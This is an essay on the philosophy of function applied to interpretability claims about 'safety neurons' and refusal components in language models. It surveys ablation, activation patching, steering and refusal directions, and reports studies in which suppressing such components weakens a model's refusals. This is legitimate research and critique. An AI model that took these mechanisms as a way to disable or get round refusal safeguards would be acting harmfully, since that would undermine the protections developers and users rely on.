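# What it means to say a network component has a safety function

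## The question, and the parts of a network it is asked about

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one piece at a time. The companies that release them as assistants train them to decline some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside a model when it declines. Many now report that refusals depend heavily on small parts of the network, which they name for safety or refusal. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) describes "safety neurons" and "refusal heads". *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) calls one group of neurons first "causal drivers of safety" and later "functional carriers of refusal behaviors". *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) attributes "safety functions" to certain neurons, largely because the model became less safe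 when researchers masked them.

Philosophers of biology have argued for decades over what makes pumping blood the function of a heart, given that hearts also do other things, such as make noise. The same question arises for networks. What has to be true of a part before we can properly say that its function is safety?

Suppose a researcher reports that one part of a model is active when the model refuses. This is a correlation, and it could hold for a part that only responds to the word "bomb" or that helps write the apology after a refusal has begun. To support the stronger claim that the part helps cause refusals, she needs an experiment in which she changes the part and the refusals change too. If she says that the part is *for* safety, she is making a further claim, and it is much less clear what experiment would support it.

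The difference between a part being active and a part causing behaviour is familiar. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from human vision. Researchers can identify an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people will sort the object. They also distinguish a part's causal relevance, meaning that changing the part changes the behaviour, from its causal role, the particular operation it performs. Philosophers disagree about whether a claim that something is "for" safety requires more than a causal role.

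### What a network consists of

A model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The lists go through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adds something to the list at every position in the text, and after the last layer the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. The numbers a model computes for a particular text are its activations. Its weights are the numbers learned in training, which stay the same from one request to the next.

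Nearly all current language models are transformers, and each transformer layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. For example, induction heads let a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by looking up an earlier "A" and what came after it (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024, *Mechanistic?*). The MLP works at one position at a time and contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result back to the stream. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) instead uses "neuron" to mean any single entry in a list of activations.

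A list of 4,000 activations also defines a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A direction is a line through that space, and its strength is how far along the line the point lies. In practice, this is calculated as a weighted sum of many activations. A *refusal direction* is one whose strength affects whether the model declines a request. The coefficients in the sum are not part of the model. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers generally have to learn them by some outside means, and that there are infinitely many directions to choose from.

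One such means is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations by combining a few directions at a time from a large set. These directions are called learned features. ("Feature" can also mean what a direction corresponds to in the text, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) try to clear up this confusion in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*.) A circuit is a group of parts that together closely reproduce the whole model's behavior on a narrow task. *Component* covers all of these, from a single neuron to a whole layer or circuit, as long as someone can single it out and change it.

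Training produces these components, usually in stages. In pretraining, developers have the network predict the next token in a large body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which may include refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. Developers teach refusal mostly in these later stages, by demonstrating or rewarding whole replies, and do not ordinarily specify what individual components, such as neurons, should do.

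### How researchers interfere with a component

Mueller and colleagues give a formula for the *indirect effect* of a component z on some measure m of the output, when the input is x:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here z₁ is the component's value in a normal run, and z₂ is a value the researcher forces on it, written as "do". If m is the probability of a refusal, the indirect effect is how much that probability falls when the researcher replaces z₁ with z₂.

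In *ablation*, the researcher typically sets the component's value to zero or to its average over many texts. The component then carries no information about the current request, and the researcher looks at how the model's behaviour changes.

*Activation patching* replaces a component's activations with those from a run of the same model on a different text. For example, one might run the model on a harmful request, substitute an attention head's activations from a harmless one, and see whether the refusal disappears. The result can depend on which other text is used and how the effect is measured.

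*Steering* means adding a vector to a model's activations, or subtracting one from them, while the model runs, to push its behaviour one way. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because it adds its own fixed vector to the stream when the context activates it.

### The dispute over the right unit

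Researchers do not agree on which of these units to study. A few years ago, many had given up on neurons. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. If that is right, researchers should look for safety functions in directions or learned features rather than in individual neurons.

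In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, Cammarata included, had misread the evidence. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main job. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis, and the estimate depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as one job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Cammarata's group at the company Goodfire, acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

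Shone and Dunlap (2026) reach a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, by asking what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their neurons adds the name "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs that activate this neuron are unrelated, but its contribution is the same both times. A label based on a component's inputs may therefore reveal little about its function. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) objects more generally that most interpretability methods look at activations, which reflect only what a unit responds to.

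The return to neurons has critics. Tigges and colleagues had found that silencing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they tested in a single model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the four families of non-modular models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but the number needed rose, from about 14,000 to about 286,000 in the Gemma 3 family. So even if nearly every neuron has a job that people can understand, explaining one refusal could involve a great many neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position, expecting superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons.

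Adding more of a direction to a model does not necessarily produce more of the same effect. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that pushes a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt built the vector to do this, so a refusal direction found by ordinary means may not behave the same way.

Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true way to divide a network. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without first deciding which is real, and the useful division depends on what one wants to explain. Hu and colleagues suggest that researchers treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis and test it against larger and smaller units. That seems right for questions of function too, since a heart can have a function and so can a valve inside it. But researchers who report safety neurons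 have usually chosen neurons as their unit before they began, and they need to defend that choice separately.

### An invented component, K

In a simple hypothetical case, someone tests a model on 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones, first with a component K working and then with K suppressed, and counts the refusals. K could be a neuron, a head or a direction.

| Requests | Refused with K working | Refused with K suppressed |
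|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful | 950 | 200 |
| 1,000 harmless | 30 | 5 |

Suppressing K in this way changes how often this model refuses these requests, and the differences are too large to be due to chance. The indirect effect on the refusal rate is 0.75 for harmful requests and 0.025 for harmless ones, a ratio of thirty to one.

Suppressing K removes 750 of 950 refusals of harmful requests (79%) and 25 of 30 refusals of harmless ones (83%). The counts differ because there were far fewer refusals of harmless requests to begin with, but the shares are nearly equal, so these figures do not show that K recognises harm. Similar shares would be expected if K only carried out refusals that other components had started. K might also respond to alarming words, and so contribute to refusing both a would-be poisoner and a programmer who asks how to kill a process. Mueller and colleagues raise the same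 worry about real models when they ask whether a refusal is caused by toxicity itself or only by a surface correlate of it, such as the mention of a demographic group.

The model still refuses 200 harmful requests when K is suppressed. Other components may have been enough for these refusals all along, or they may have taken over only once K was suppressed, since later parts of a network can partly compensate when researchers ablate attention heads. If they took over, the drop of 750 understates what K normally does. The drop could also overstate K's role if suppressing K disrupted other parts of the model, so a careful experimenter would suppress random components of the same size for comparison, as *Who Transfers Safety?* did with neurons.

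*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns more generally that standard methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights that have learned nothing. The four counts in the table are observations of what the model did, so the warning does not apply to them. It does apply to any explanation of the counts, including "K recognises harm", until someone has tested that explanation against alternatives.

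The counts also measure refusals rather than harm prevented, and the two can differ. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports a model in which removing a set of "safety neurons" changed the wording of replies without producing harmful content. The table also doesn't show how K arose, which could differ between two models with the same four counts. Fine-tuning may have built K from scratch, or pretraining may have produced it for some other purpose, such as writing dialogue in which people say no, and fine-tuning may then have put it to new use.

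### Why the word "for" matters

A researcher who reported only what K causes would avoid the difficulty, but could not distinguish a malfunction from the end of a lucky effect. An inspector will call a warped fire door that won't close defective because it is still for holding back fire. Nobody says that a heavy bookcase has malfunctioned when it burns, even if it slowed an earlier fire by luck.

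With K working, the model still answers 50 of the harmful requests. If K's function is to get harmful requests refused, some of those 50 may be malfunctions and should be investigated. If K has effects but no function, it influences some requests and not others, and nothing in K has gone wrong. The harmless requests are harder to classify. The model refuses at least 25 of them that it would answer with K suppressed. Those refusals could be errors, or they could be a side effect of K performing its function, just as a heart makes noise while pumping. Or, if K's function is to refuse anything with alarming words in it, K is working correctly and the problem is in the training.

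"For" also suggests why a thing exists. Saying that a building has fire doors for holding back fire is usually understood to explain why someone put them there. The parallel claim about K is that it is in the network because it makes the model refuse harmful requests. That is a claim about the history of training, and it could be false of a component that passed every test in the table. Some philosophers hold that a statement of function makes no claim about such history, and that K's function is whatever K contributes to something the whole model can do.

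## Function as contribution to what a system can do

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, gave this view its standard form. He thought a thing's function explains why it is there only if people made or placed it deliberately, whereas most philosophers before him had assumed that it does so in general. He imagined a sundial in a ruined building whose pointer turns out to be a piece of fallen masonry, stuck by chance in a mosaic. Local people have told the time by it for centuries, so its function is to cast a shadow. But this function doesn't explain why the masonry is there, because nobody put it there for that purpose.

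What a function does explain, for Cummins, is something that a larger system can do. A part x functions as an F in a system s, relative to an analysis A of the system's capacity to G, if and only if:

- x is capable of F-ing in s, and
- A explains appropriately and adequately how s can G, partly by citing x's capacity to F.

The circulatory system carries oxygen and waste around the body. Physiologists explain this partly by the heart's pumping, so the heart functions as a pump in that system. Philosophers call this a *causal-role function*.

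Under this definition, a part's function does not depend on its history or on any benefit it brings. Cummins says that enabling pigeons to fly would still be a function of their wings even if flying stopped helping them to survive. A part also does not have to be indispensable. A left kidney has the function of removing waste from the blood, even though the body could normally manage without it. So although the model still refuses 200 harmful requests when K is suppressed, that is no reason to deny that K has a function.

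Because nearly everything contributes to something, Cummins needs a way to set aside trivial analyses. He suggests that an analysis is more worth giving when the parts' capacities are simpler than the capacity they explain and different in kind from it, and when the parts must be organised in a complex way to produce that capacity. He gives a deliberately poor example, in which each part of the circulatory system makes its own sound, the sounds combine, and the heart contributes the throb. This is true, but it explains a sound by its component sounds and involves hardly any organisation. Cummins admits that the difference between trivial and worthwhile analyses is one of degree.

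Amundson and Lauder (1994), in *Function Without Purpose*, defend causal-role functions as the notion anatomists ordinarily work with, and use a jaw to illustrate the conditions. If a jaw crushes food simply because one strong muscle pulls two bones together, saying that the muscle functions to pull the bones together adds almost nothing. Now suppose that the jaw rolls and grinds, and that the muscle is far too weak to crush anything. Instead, it moves one bone, at the right point in the cycle, to where the bone can support another movement. In this case, stating the muscle's function is informative about how the jaw works.

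Craver (2001) argues in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy* that Cummins's conditions are only symptoms of what makes an analysis interesting. An analysis is interesting because the parts form a mechanism, acting on one another in a definite arrangement and order. Craver contrasts the circulatory system, where a heart cannot be exchanged for a kidney, with a glass of gin, where any spoonful can replace any other and stirring leaves the volume unchanged.

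K may supply the largest of many independent pushes that add up to a refusal, like a large measure of gin. Or it may collect signals from earlier components and pass on a result that later ones need, which would make it more like the heart. The four counts in the table fit both possibilities.

### One component with two functions

Applying the definition to K requires choosing a system and a capacity. Here, the system is the model and the capacity is declining requests. In an invented analysis, components in early layers respond to particular features of a request, such as the name of a poison. K sums their outputs and, if the total is high enough, adds a vector to the residual stream. Components in later layers respond to that vector by making words of refusal more probable. Relative to this analysis, K functions as a trigger for refusals. K performs that function whether the model turns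 away a poisoner or the programmer who wants to kill a process, since both times the model declines a request.

A model can't keep users from harm by itself, because whether they come to harm also depends on what they would have done with an answer and what else they can find. If keeping users from harm is the capacity being analyzed, the system therefore has to include at least the user, and probably much of the user's surroundings. An analysis of that system might cite K as something that withholds dangerous information from people who would have hurt themselves with it. Refusing the programmer doesn't serve this function. Strictly speaking, neither does refusing the poisoner, whose victim probably isn't a user. K may not have this function at all. If the people at risk could quickly find the same information elsewhere, or if they needed a careful answer more than a refusal, an adequate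 explanation of how users stay unharmed would not include K.

K has the same weights and the same effect on refusals in both cases. Cummins describes a similar situation on an assembly line that makes several products, where something a worker does may be his function with respect to one product but irrelevant to another.

Craver gives four descriptions of what a heart does: it contracts, it expels blood, it pumps blood through the circulatory system, and it distributes oxygen and calories to the body. A heart can contract on its own, but it needs blood to expel, vessels to pump the blood through, and oxygen to distribute. A similar list for K could say that it adds a vector to the residual stream, triggers refusals, and keeps somebody from harm. Each later description depends on more things outside K, and a researcher with good evidence for one description may have none for the next.

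Interpretability researchers often describe components only at the lower levels of this list. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends describing a component's "functional role" by what activates it, what happens afterwards, or preferably both. Such a description can be correct without naming any capacity of the whole system, in which case it doesn't yet state a function in Cummins's sense. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) comes closer by saying the field should aim to find components whose activations are causally responsible for specific behaviours. Refusing is one such behaviour, but keeping users from harm is an outcome outside the model that may or may not occur.

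### Clouds, dirt and the sound of the heart

Critics most often complain that the definition is too broad. The philosopher Ruth Millikan objected that it would give clouds the function of making rain in the water cycle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives the example of a bit of dirt that lodges in a pipe and happens to work as a one-way valve. The definition might also make producing sound a function of the heart, because the sound helps doctors make a diagnosis.

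Cummins and Craver can say that making noise is a function of the heart relative to diagnosis. Cummins remarks that "the heart functions as a noise-maker" wouldn't sound odd if someone were explaining a psychological effect of heartbeats. Craver adds that the noise may help a fetus's hearing develop. Pumping seems to be *the* function of the heart because people usually have circulation in mind without saying so.

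Amundson and Lauder reply that no working scientist would give such an analysis of clouds, because clouds have too little organisation for it to reveal. They grant that the definition departs from ordinary speech, but they want one that fits what scientists do. Millikan asks for the same allowance for her own account.

This reply is weaker for neural networks. Amundson and Lauder rely on a fact they credit to Millikan, that things with interesting causal-role functions either have a history of natural selection or were made by creatures that do. Clouds are excluded because they have neither the history nor the organisation. But a large trained network has complex organisation almost everywhere, whatever it is doing. K's contribution to irritating programmers could have as intricate an analysis as its contribution to turning away poisoners, and so could another component's contribution to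 writing clear instructions for a weapon. A causal-role function can therefore be a contribution to something bad. Craver accepts the equivalent in medicine, where hardened arteries and irregular heartbeats have mechanisms too.

Some philosophers restrict which contributions count as functions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davies allows functions only in hierarchically organised systems, a restriction that would probably exclude little in a network of layers and circuits. *Teleological Functions* (2021) favours a goal-contribution account, on which a function has to contribute to a goal. That might well exclude irritating programmers as a function, but somebody would then have to decide whether the goals that count are the model's, if it has any, the developer's or the user's.

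### The analyst's choice

If K's function depends on which capacity someone decides to explain, functions can seem to be a matter of taste. Craver concedes that functions depend on a perspective. Researchers have to agree that a capacity matters before they can say what contributes to it. He doesn't think this is unique to functions, because people who explain an event also select the causes that interest them.

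A claim about function can still be wrong despite this dependence, just as a claim about distance can be wrong even though distance depends on a starting point. Once a researcher has named the model as her system and refusal as her capacity, her preferences have no bearing on whether K contributes in the way she describes. But the choice may affect more than Craver allows. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues against him that if functions depend on a perspective, then so do the levels into which he divides a mechanism. For networks, this would mean that what counts as a part of "the refusal circuit" also depends on the capacity under study. This is consistent with Williams and colleagues' doubt that there is one true way to divide a network.

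A more practical danger is that researchers give the capacity a grander name than their analysis supports. Amundson and Lauder note that an anatomist may study a fish's jaw because the fish eats snails, but the snails play no part in her account of how the jaw works. Similarly, a researcher may study K because she cares about safety, but her account of how K triggers refusals would be the same if she had been studying rudeness. In that case, the word "safety" in "safety neuron" describes her reason for studying the neuron rather than a finding about it.

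A description of function can also be too coarse. Every muscle and bone in a fish's jaw helps the fish chew, so saying that a part is "for chewing" doesn't distinguish it from the rest. The anatomist is trying to find the causal role of each part. Similarly, calling a detector of dangerous topics, a trigger for refusals and a component that words the apology all "safety components" doesn't distinguish their roles.

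### What brain research suggests about K

Neuroscientists have long tried to say what single parts of a complicated network contribute. *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions* (Mace, 2025) looks at experiments on the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Researchers identified cells there that were active while mice explored an unfamiliar place. They then used light to switch on those cells while the mice learned to fear a different place. Back in the original place, where nothing bad had happened, the mice froze. The researchers concluded that the cells stored a memory of the place. Mace counts at least six functions that fit the result, including storing the whole memory, storing part of it, and indexing a memory stored in the cortex. Storing the memory and indexing it are incompatible, so at least one of these candidates is wrong.

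Mace concludes that nobody can observe a function directly. Researchers infer it by eliminating rival explanations, which they draw from earlier work and their own interests. A later group suppressed the dentate gyrus in mice at different stages. The mice needed it to learn which place was dangerous, but they could still remember the place when it was suppressed afterwards. They seemed to confuse the dangerous place with another only when the group added a similar one to the test. K's function is no easier to infer. The counts in the table would fit a detector of harm, a trigger for refusals, or a component that merely makes the real trigger more sensitive.

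The same part may have more than one function. Barack (2024), in *Context and Neural Function*, reports that neurons in the visual area MT signal motion in some situations and depth in others. Some sites in the rat nucleus accumbens switch more drastically, producing desire in quiet, homelike surroundings and dread in loud ones. Barack deals with such cases by separating what a part is competent to do from what it is doing at the moment. A piston compresses fuel and air while a car accelerates, but it is still competent to compress air alone, as it does when the driver uses the engine as a brake. On Barack's scheme, a full statement of a function names the part and its activity, the system, the context, what the activity achieves there, and the goal it serves.

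K might likewise trigger refusals when a user asks for something dangerous and help a character turn down a marriage proposal when the model is writing a story. Cummins's definition allows K to have both functions. A researcher who tests K only on dangerous requests will find only the first, and may not foresee the other effects of removing K.

Barack also points out that changes in the surrounding network can take away a part's competence. Fine-tuning could do this to K without changing K's own weights. If components in later layers stopped responding to K's vector, K would compute the same thing as before but would no longer function as a trigger for refusals, because a component's causal-role function always depends on the rest of the system as well as on the component.

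Anatomists disagree about whether a capacity that a part has but never uses is a function. Amundson and Lauder cite two anatomists, Bock and von Wahlert, who would say it is. They suggest testing a muscle at 40% of its resting length even if it never contracts by more than 10% in the living animal. Cummins is stricter, because an unused capacity explains nothing the system does. This matters for steering, where a researcher can push K to levels it never reaches in ordinary use. If the model then refuses everything, she has learned what K can do at those levels, but it may not do this normally.

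### Components that fail

The hardest problem for Cummins is malfunction. His definition gives x the function of F-ing only if x can F. A heart too deformed to pump therefore doesn't have the function of pumping, and a K that has stopped triggering refusals has lost its function rather than malfunctioned. That seems wrong, since we think the deformed heart is supposed to pump. This problem is a main reason Millikan and others define functions by history instead. Cummins says in a footnote that people who have a designer's intention in mind may properly say a thing's function is to prevent accidents, "though it is not actually capable of doing so", but he sets such intentions aside as irrelevant to the natural sciences.

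Amundson and Lauder answer that anatomists can recognise a malformed heart without asking about its function, by its tissue, its connections to other organs and the way it grew in the embryo. Craver adds that we can then compare it with what hearts generally do, which works because there are many hearts. K may be part of only one model, and if developers train a second model from a fresh random start, behaviour may be the only basis for calling any of its neurons K's counterpart. Comparison is easier among models fine-tuned from the same original, because K occupies the same position in each. Suppose K triggers refusals in nineteen such models but not in the twentieth. On Craver's approach one could call the twentieth K broken, although the people who fine-tuned that model may have wanted this change.

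*Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* tries to account for malfunction within Cummins's definition. A failing heart may be able to pump well enough with medication but not without it. These are two different capacities, and the heart is dysfunctional because it lacks the one for normal circumstances. Similarly, K might trigger refusals of short requests but not of very long ones. Missing the very long ones is a malfunction if such requests are normal for this model, and otherwise just a limit on what K can do.

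The proposal is good but incomplete, because facts about what K contributes don't settle which circumstances are normal. Barack needs a similar standard to distinguish a part that fails from one that was never competent, and finds it in evolution, development, learning and control, most of which are matters of history. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that explanations of how bodies and brains work rely on a notion of normal function that differs from Cummins's. So anyone who says K malfunctioned on the 50 harmful requests that the model answered is relying on a standard from elsewhere, whether K's history or what its developers wanted.

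### What the claim about K comes to

On Cummins's account, "K has a safety function" is incomplete, just as "Tom is taller" is, because it doesn't specify a system or a capacity. "Safety" could mean declining harmful requests, keeping users from harm or keeping other people safe from users, and K could contribute to any one of these without contributing to the others. Evidence can't support or refute the claim until someone names the system and the capacity.

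A complete claim about K's function might read: "In this model, when a user makes a single request in English, K turns signals of danger from earlier layers into a signal that later layers express as a refusal." This is less impressive than "K is a safety neuron", but other researchers can test each part of it. They can check whether K receives such signals, whether later layers use its output, and whether the same holds in long conversations or other languages. The claim that K helps keep users from harm is about a larger system that includes the users, so it requires evidence about them as well as the network.

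## What switching a component off or turning it up can show

A researcher has to know what K receives, what it sends and what uses its output before saying that K turns signals of danger into a signal that later layers express as a refusal. Most reports of safety components start with much less information. Even a small language model has several hundred thousand neurons, too many to study one at a time, so researchers score every neuron or attention head and intervene on the highest scorers. They often apply the label "safety" at the scoring stage, so it matters what the score measures.

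### How researchers choose the components

One approach compares a model before and after safety training. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, gave both versions the same text and measured how much each neuron's activation differed between them. They took the 20,000 neurons with the largest differences, which made up between 2.9% and 5.7% of the neurons in the three models they studied. They then ran the version without safety training, but gave those neurons the values they had in the safety-trained version. This recovered over 90% of the trained version's safety score. Doing the same with random neurons, drawn in matching numbers from each layer, had no such effect.

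This score measures change using squared differences, so a drop in a neuron's activation counts as much as an equal rise. Either may have happened because safety training made replies politer or shorter. Chen and colleagues found that the words most strongly associated with their top neurons had nothing to do with safety. When they repeated the procedure for helpfulness, they found many of the same neurons, but with different activation patterns. Their comparison with random neurons is also weaker than it looks, because safety training barely alters most neurons, and giving such a neuron its value from the trained version changes almost nothing. The experiment does show that the effect of the training is concentrated in a small share of the neurons, but these could easily include neurons that set the tone of every reply.

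Another approach is to look for components that are active on harmful requests and quiet on harmless ones. *Who Transfers Safety?* starts with the neurons that are active on unsafe requests and subtracts those that are also active on ordinary requests, because many neurons respond to general meaning rather than to malicious intent. This measures selectivity. The subtraction removes neurons that respond to what the two sets of requests have in common, but it leaves those that respond to any difference between the sets, including subject matter, vocabulary and the fact that the model is about to refuse one of them. It also discards any component that is active on both sets, even if refusals depend on it.

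The paper also reports fewer of these neurons in languages for which models have less training data, and it presents this scarcity as a main reason models are less safe in those languages. But the low refusal rate could instead explain the scarcity, because if a model seldom refuses in a language, for whatever reason, there will be less refusal-related activity to find.

A third score measures how far a component's output points along the refusal direction. In *From Detection to Refusal*, the researchers used pairs of requests that differ in a single word, such as one about making a bomb and one about making a model. They averaged the activations over the model's replies to each kind of request and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is the refusal direction, d. If a component adds the vector o to the residual stream, on average, during a reply to a harmful request, its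 score is

c = average of (o · d)

where the dot product o · d is large if o is long and points the same way as d. This is closer to a function than the other scores, because it concerns what a component contributes. However, d comes from whole replies, so it reflects everything that distinguishes a refusal from a set of instructions, including the apology. A head that only supplies the words "I'm sorry" could score very well. The score also doesn't tell us whether later layers make any use of what the component adds.

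The same researchers identify "harmful detection heads" by how much more they attend to "bomb" than to "model" in otherwise identical requests. A head that attends to any striking word would pass this test. Pairs in which both words are harmless but only one is striking would help rule that out.

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) object in *SafeSeek* that scores like these rely on rules of thumb and tend to pick out isolated parts. Their algorithm searches for a small set of heads and neurons that reproduces the model's behaviour on a collection of safety examples. One search found a set containing about 3% of the heads and 0.8% of the neurons. Removing these greatly weakened the model's refusals while preserving most of its performance on general tests. This is better evidence than the scores provide that the parts work together. But a set that reproduces refusals has to include whatever the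 model needs to write them, so membership alone doesn't show that a neuron is involved in recognising danger.

### From information to a role

Hu and colleagues distinguish several steps between finding a component and knowing what it does. Suppose a probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, can classify requests as harmful or harmless from K's activation. Information about harm is then present in K, but the model may not use it. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their task didn't require. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to change it and find that later computations change as expected.

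To show that K is *causally relevant* to refusals, she can suppress K and count the refusals. She can't tell from this whether the information the probe found was responsible, because suppressing K removes everything K carries. K might hold information about harm and also add a constant amount that later layers depend on, and the refusals might stop because the constant is missing. She also can't identify K's *causal role* this way, because suppressing any of many different operations could produce the same fall in refusals.

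Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about refusal using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder" of three kinds of question. Observation, the lowest rung, can show that a layer's activations predict refusal, but not that the layer computes it, because something earlier in the network may influence both. Intervention, the middle rung, can show that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses under the conditions tested. It can't show that they are *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of attack. The top rung, the counterfactual, concerns what change inside the model would have made it refuse a particular harmful request that it answered.

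The counts for K are on the middle rung. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 950 to 200, a net loss of 750. If the model had refused all of those 200 requests before, exactly 750 refusals depended on K. But if the 200 include all 50 requests that the model used to answer, 800 refusals depended on K, and K was preventing 50 others.

A list of the requests on which the model's response changed would settle this, because a researcher can run the same request with and without K, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. Joshi and colleagues argue that anyone making a claim about a single case must say what stays fixed when K changes. That seems too strict if we only want to know what this model does on this request with K set to zero, but it is fair if we want to know whether K was needed, because later components may behave differently when K is absent.

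Most researchers want their findings to hold beyond the requests they tested. Joshi and colleagues argue that this requires being explicit about four things:

- The *estimand* is the exact quantity the researcher wants to know, such as the average fall in refusals over a given kind of request.
- The *intervention class* is the set of manipulations the claim covers. Setting K to zero and setting it to its average value may have different effects.
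- The *equivalence class* contains all the hypotheses that the evidence cannot tell apart.
- *Transportability* concerns the conditions under which a result carries over to a new setting, such as another language or a longer conversation.

To illustrate an equivalence class, they imagine two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and nobody can tell them apart without a magnet. Similarly, testing K on another 10,000 requests would make the estimate of its effect more precise, but finding out whether K detects harm or triggers refusals takes a different kind of experiment.

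In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The figure is rough because they treated verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" as causal claims, and they acknowledge that some researchers may use these words only by convention.

### When removing a part misleads

Around 1960, the psychologist Richard Gregory gave a well-known warning about removal experiments. Removing a resistor from a radio may make it howl, but that doesn't mean the resistor's function was to suppress howling. An amplifier howls when some of its output leaks back into its input and is amplified again, and removing a resistor can cause this just by changing the voltages elsewhere in the set. Without the resistor, the radio is a different machine from the one the experimenter wanted to understand.

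Designers of valve amplifiers sometimes fit a resistor to suppress howling, but removing a resistor fitted for another purpose might produce the same howl. An engineer therefore can't tell from the removal alone whether a resistor is a howl suppressor. She also needs to know how the amplifier works. On Cummins's account, likewise, the result of a removal is only evidence for an analysis of how the whole system works. If a model gives dangerous answers when component K is suppressed, K may have been preventing them, or it may have been supplying something ordinary that the rest of the network needs in order to refuse.

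A part may not be specialised for a behaviour even if removing it stops that behaviour and leaves others alone. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated a chip from early home computers and game consoles, treating three video games as its behaviours. They removed its transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the few hundred others stopped only one game. The usual reasoning would treat those that stopped only *Donkey Kong* as specialised for that game, although each transistor is just a simple switch.

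Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to simple circuits, such as those that add numbers, and a game may fail without one of them because its program relies on an operation that the other two programs don't use. With a different set of games, different transistors would look specialised. K's apparent connection with harmful requests likewise depends on what else the researcher tested. If K also helps the network write characters who turn down marriage proposals, she won't notice unless she asks it for stories.

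The comparison is limited because the chip's makers did not adapt it to *Donkey Kong*, so a transistor dedicated to that game was always unlikely. Developers do train models to refuse, and training could produce a component that does little else. The chip experiment shows that selective damage is poor evidence of specialisation, but some components may still be specialised.

Removing a part can also disrupt other parts that would work well without it. Hu and colleagues give the example of a zebra finch study, *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015). A small brain area called Nif sends signals to another area, HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the finch's song. When the researchers silenced Nif with a drug, the birds' songs deteriorated and resembled the babbling of young birds. In other birds, the researchers destroyed Nif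 permanently. When these birds began singing again two days later, their songs were much as before, although they hadn't practised in the meantime.

Recordings helped explain the difference. Activity in HVC dropped sharply when Nif was destroyed, then recovered over the following hours and days, and the song recovered with it. HVC could evidently produce the song without Nif, but not immediately after losing an input it normally received. Otchy and colleagues found the same contrast in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing the motor cortex ruined the skill, but rats whose motor cortex had been destroyed could still perform it when tested days later.

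Permanent damage can mislead as well. *Methods matter*, a review of such techniques in animals, describes two brain areas that can each set off rapid eye movements. Losing either one causes only temporary difficulty, but losing both causes lasting problems. An animal may therefore recover because the lost part wasn't needed, or because another part can do the same job. Karl Deisseroth, who helped develop the use of light to control neurons, told Reardon (2015) in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* that any one manipulation may reveal only part of the picture.

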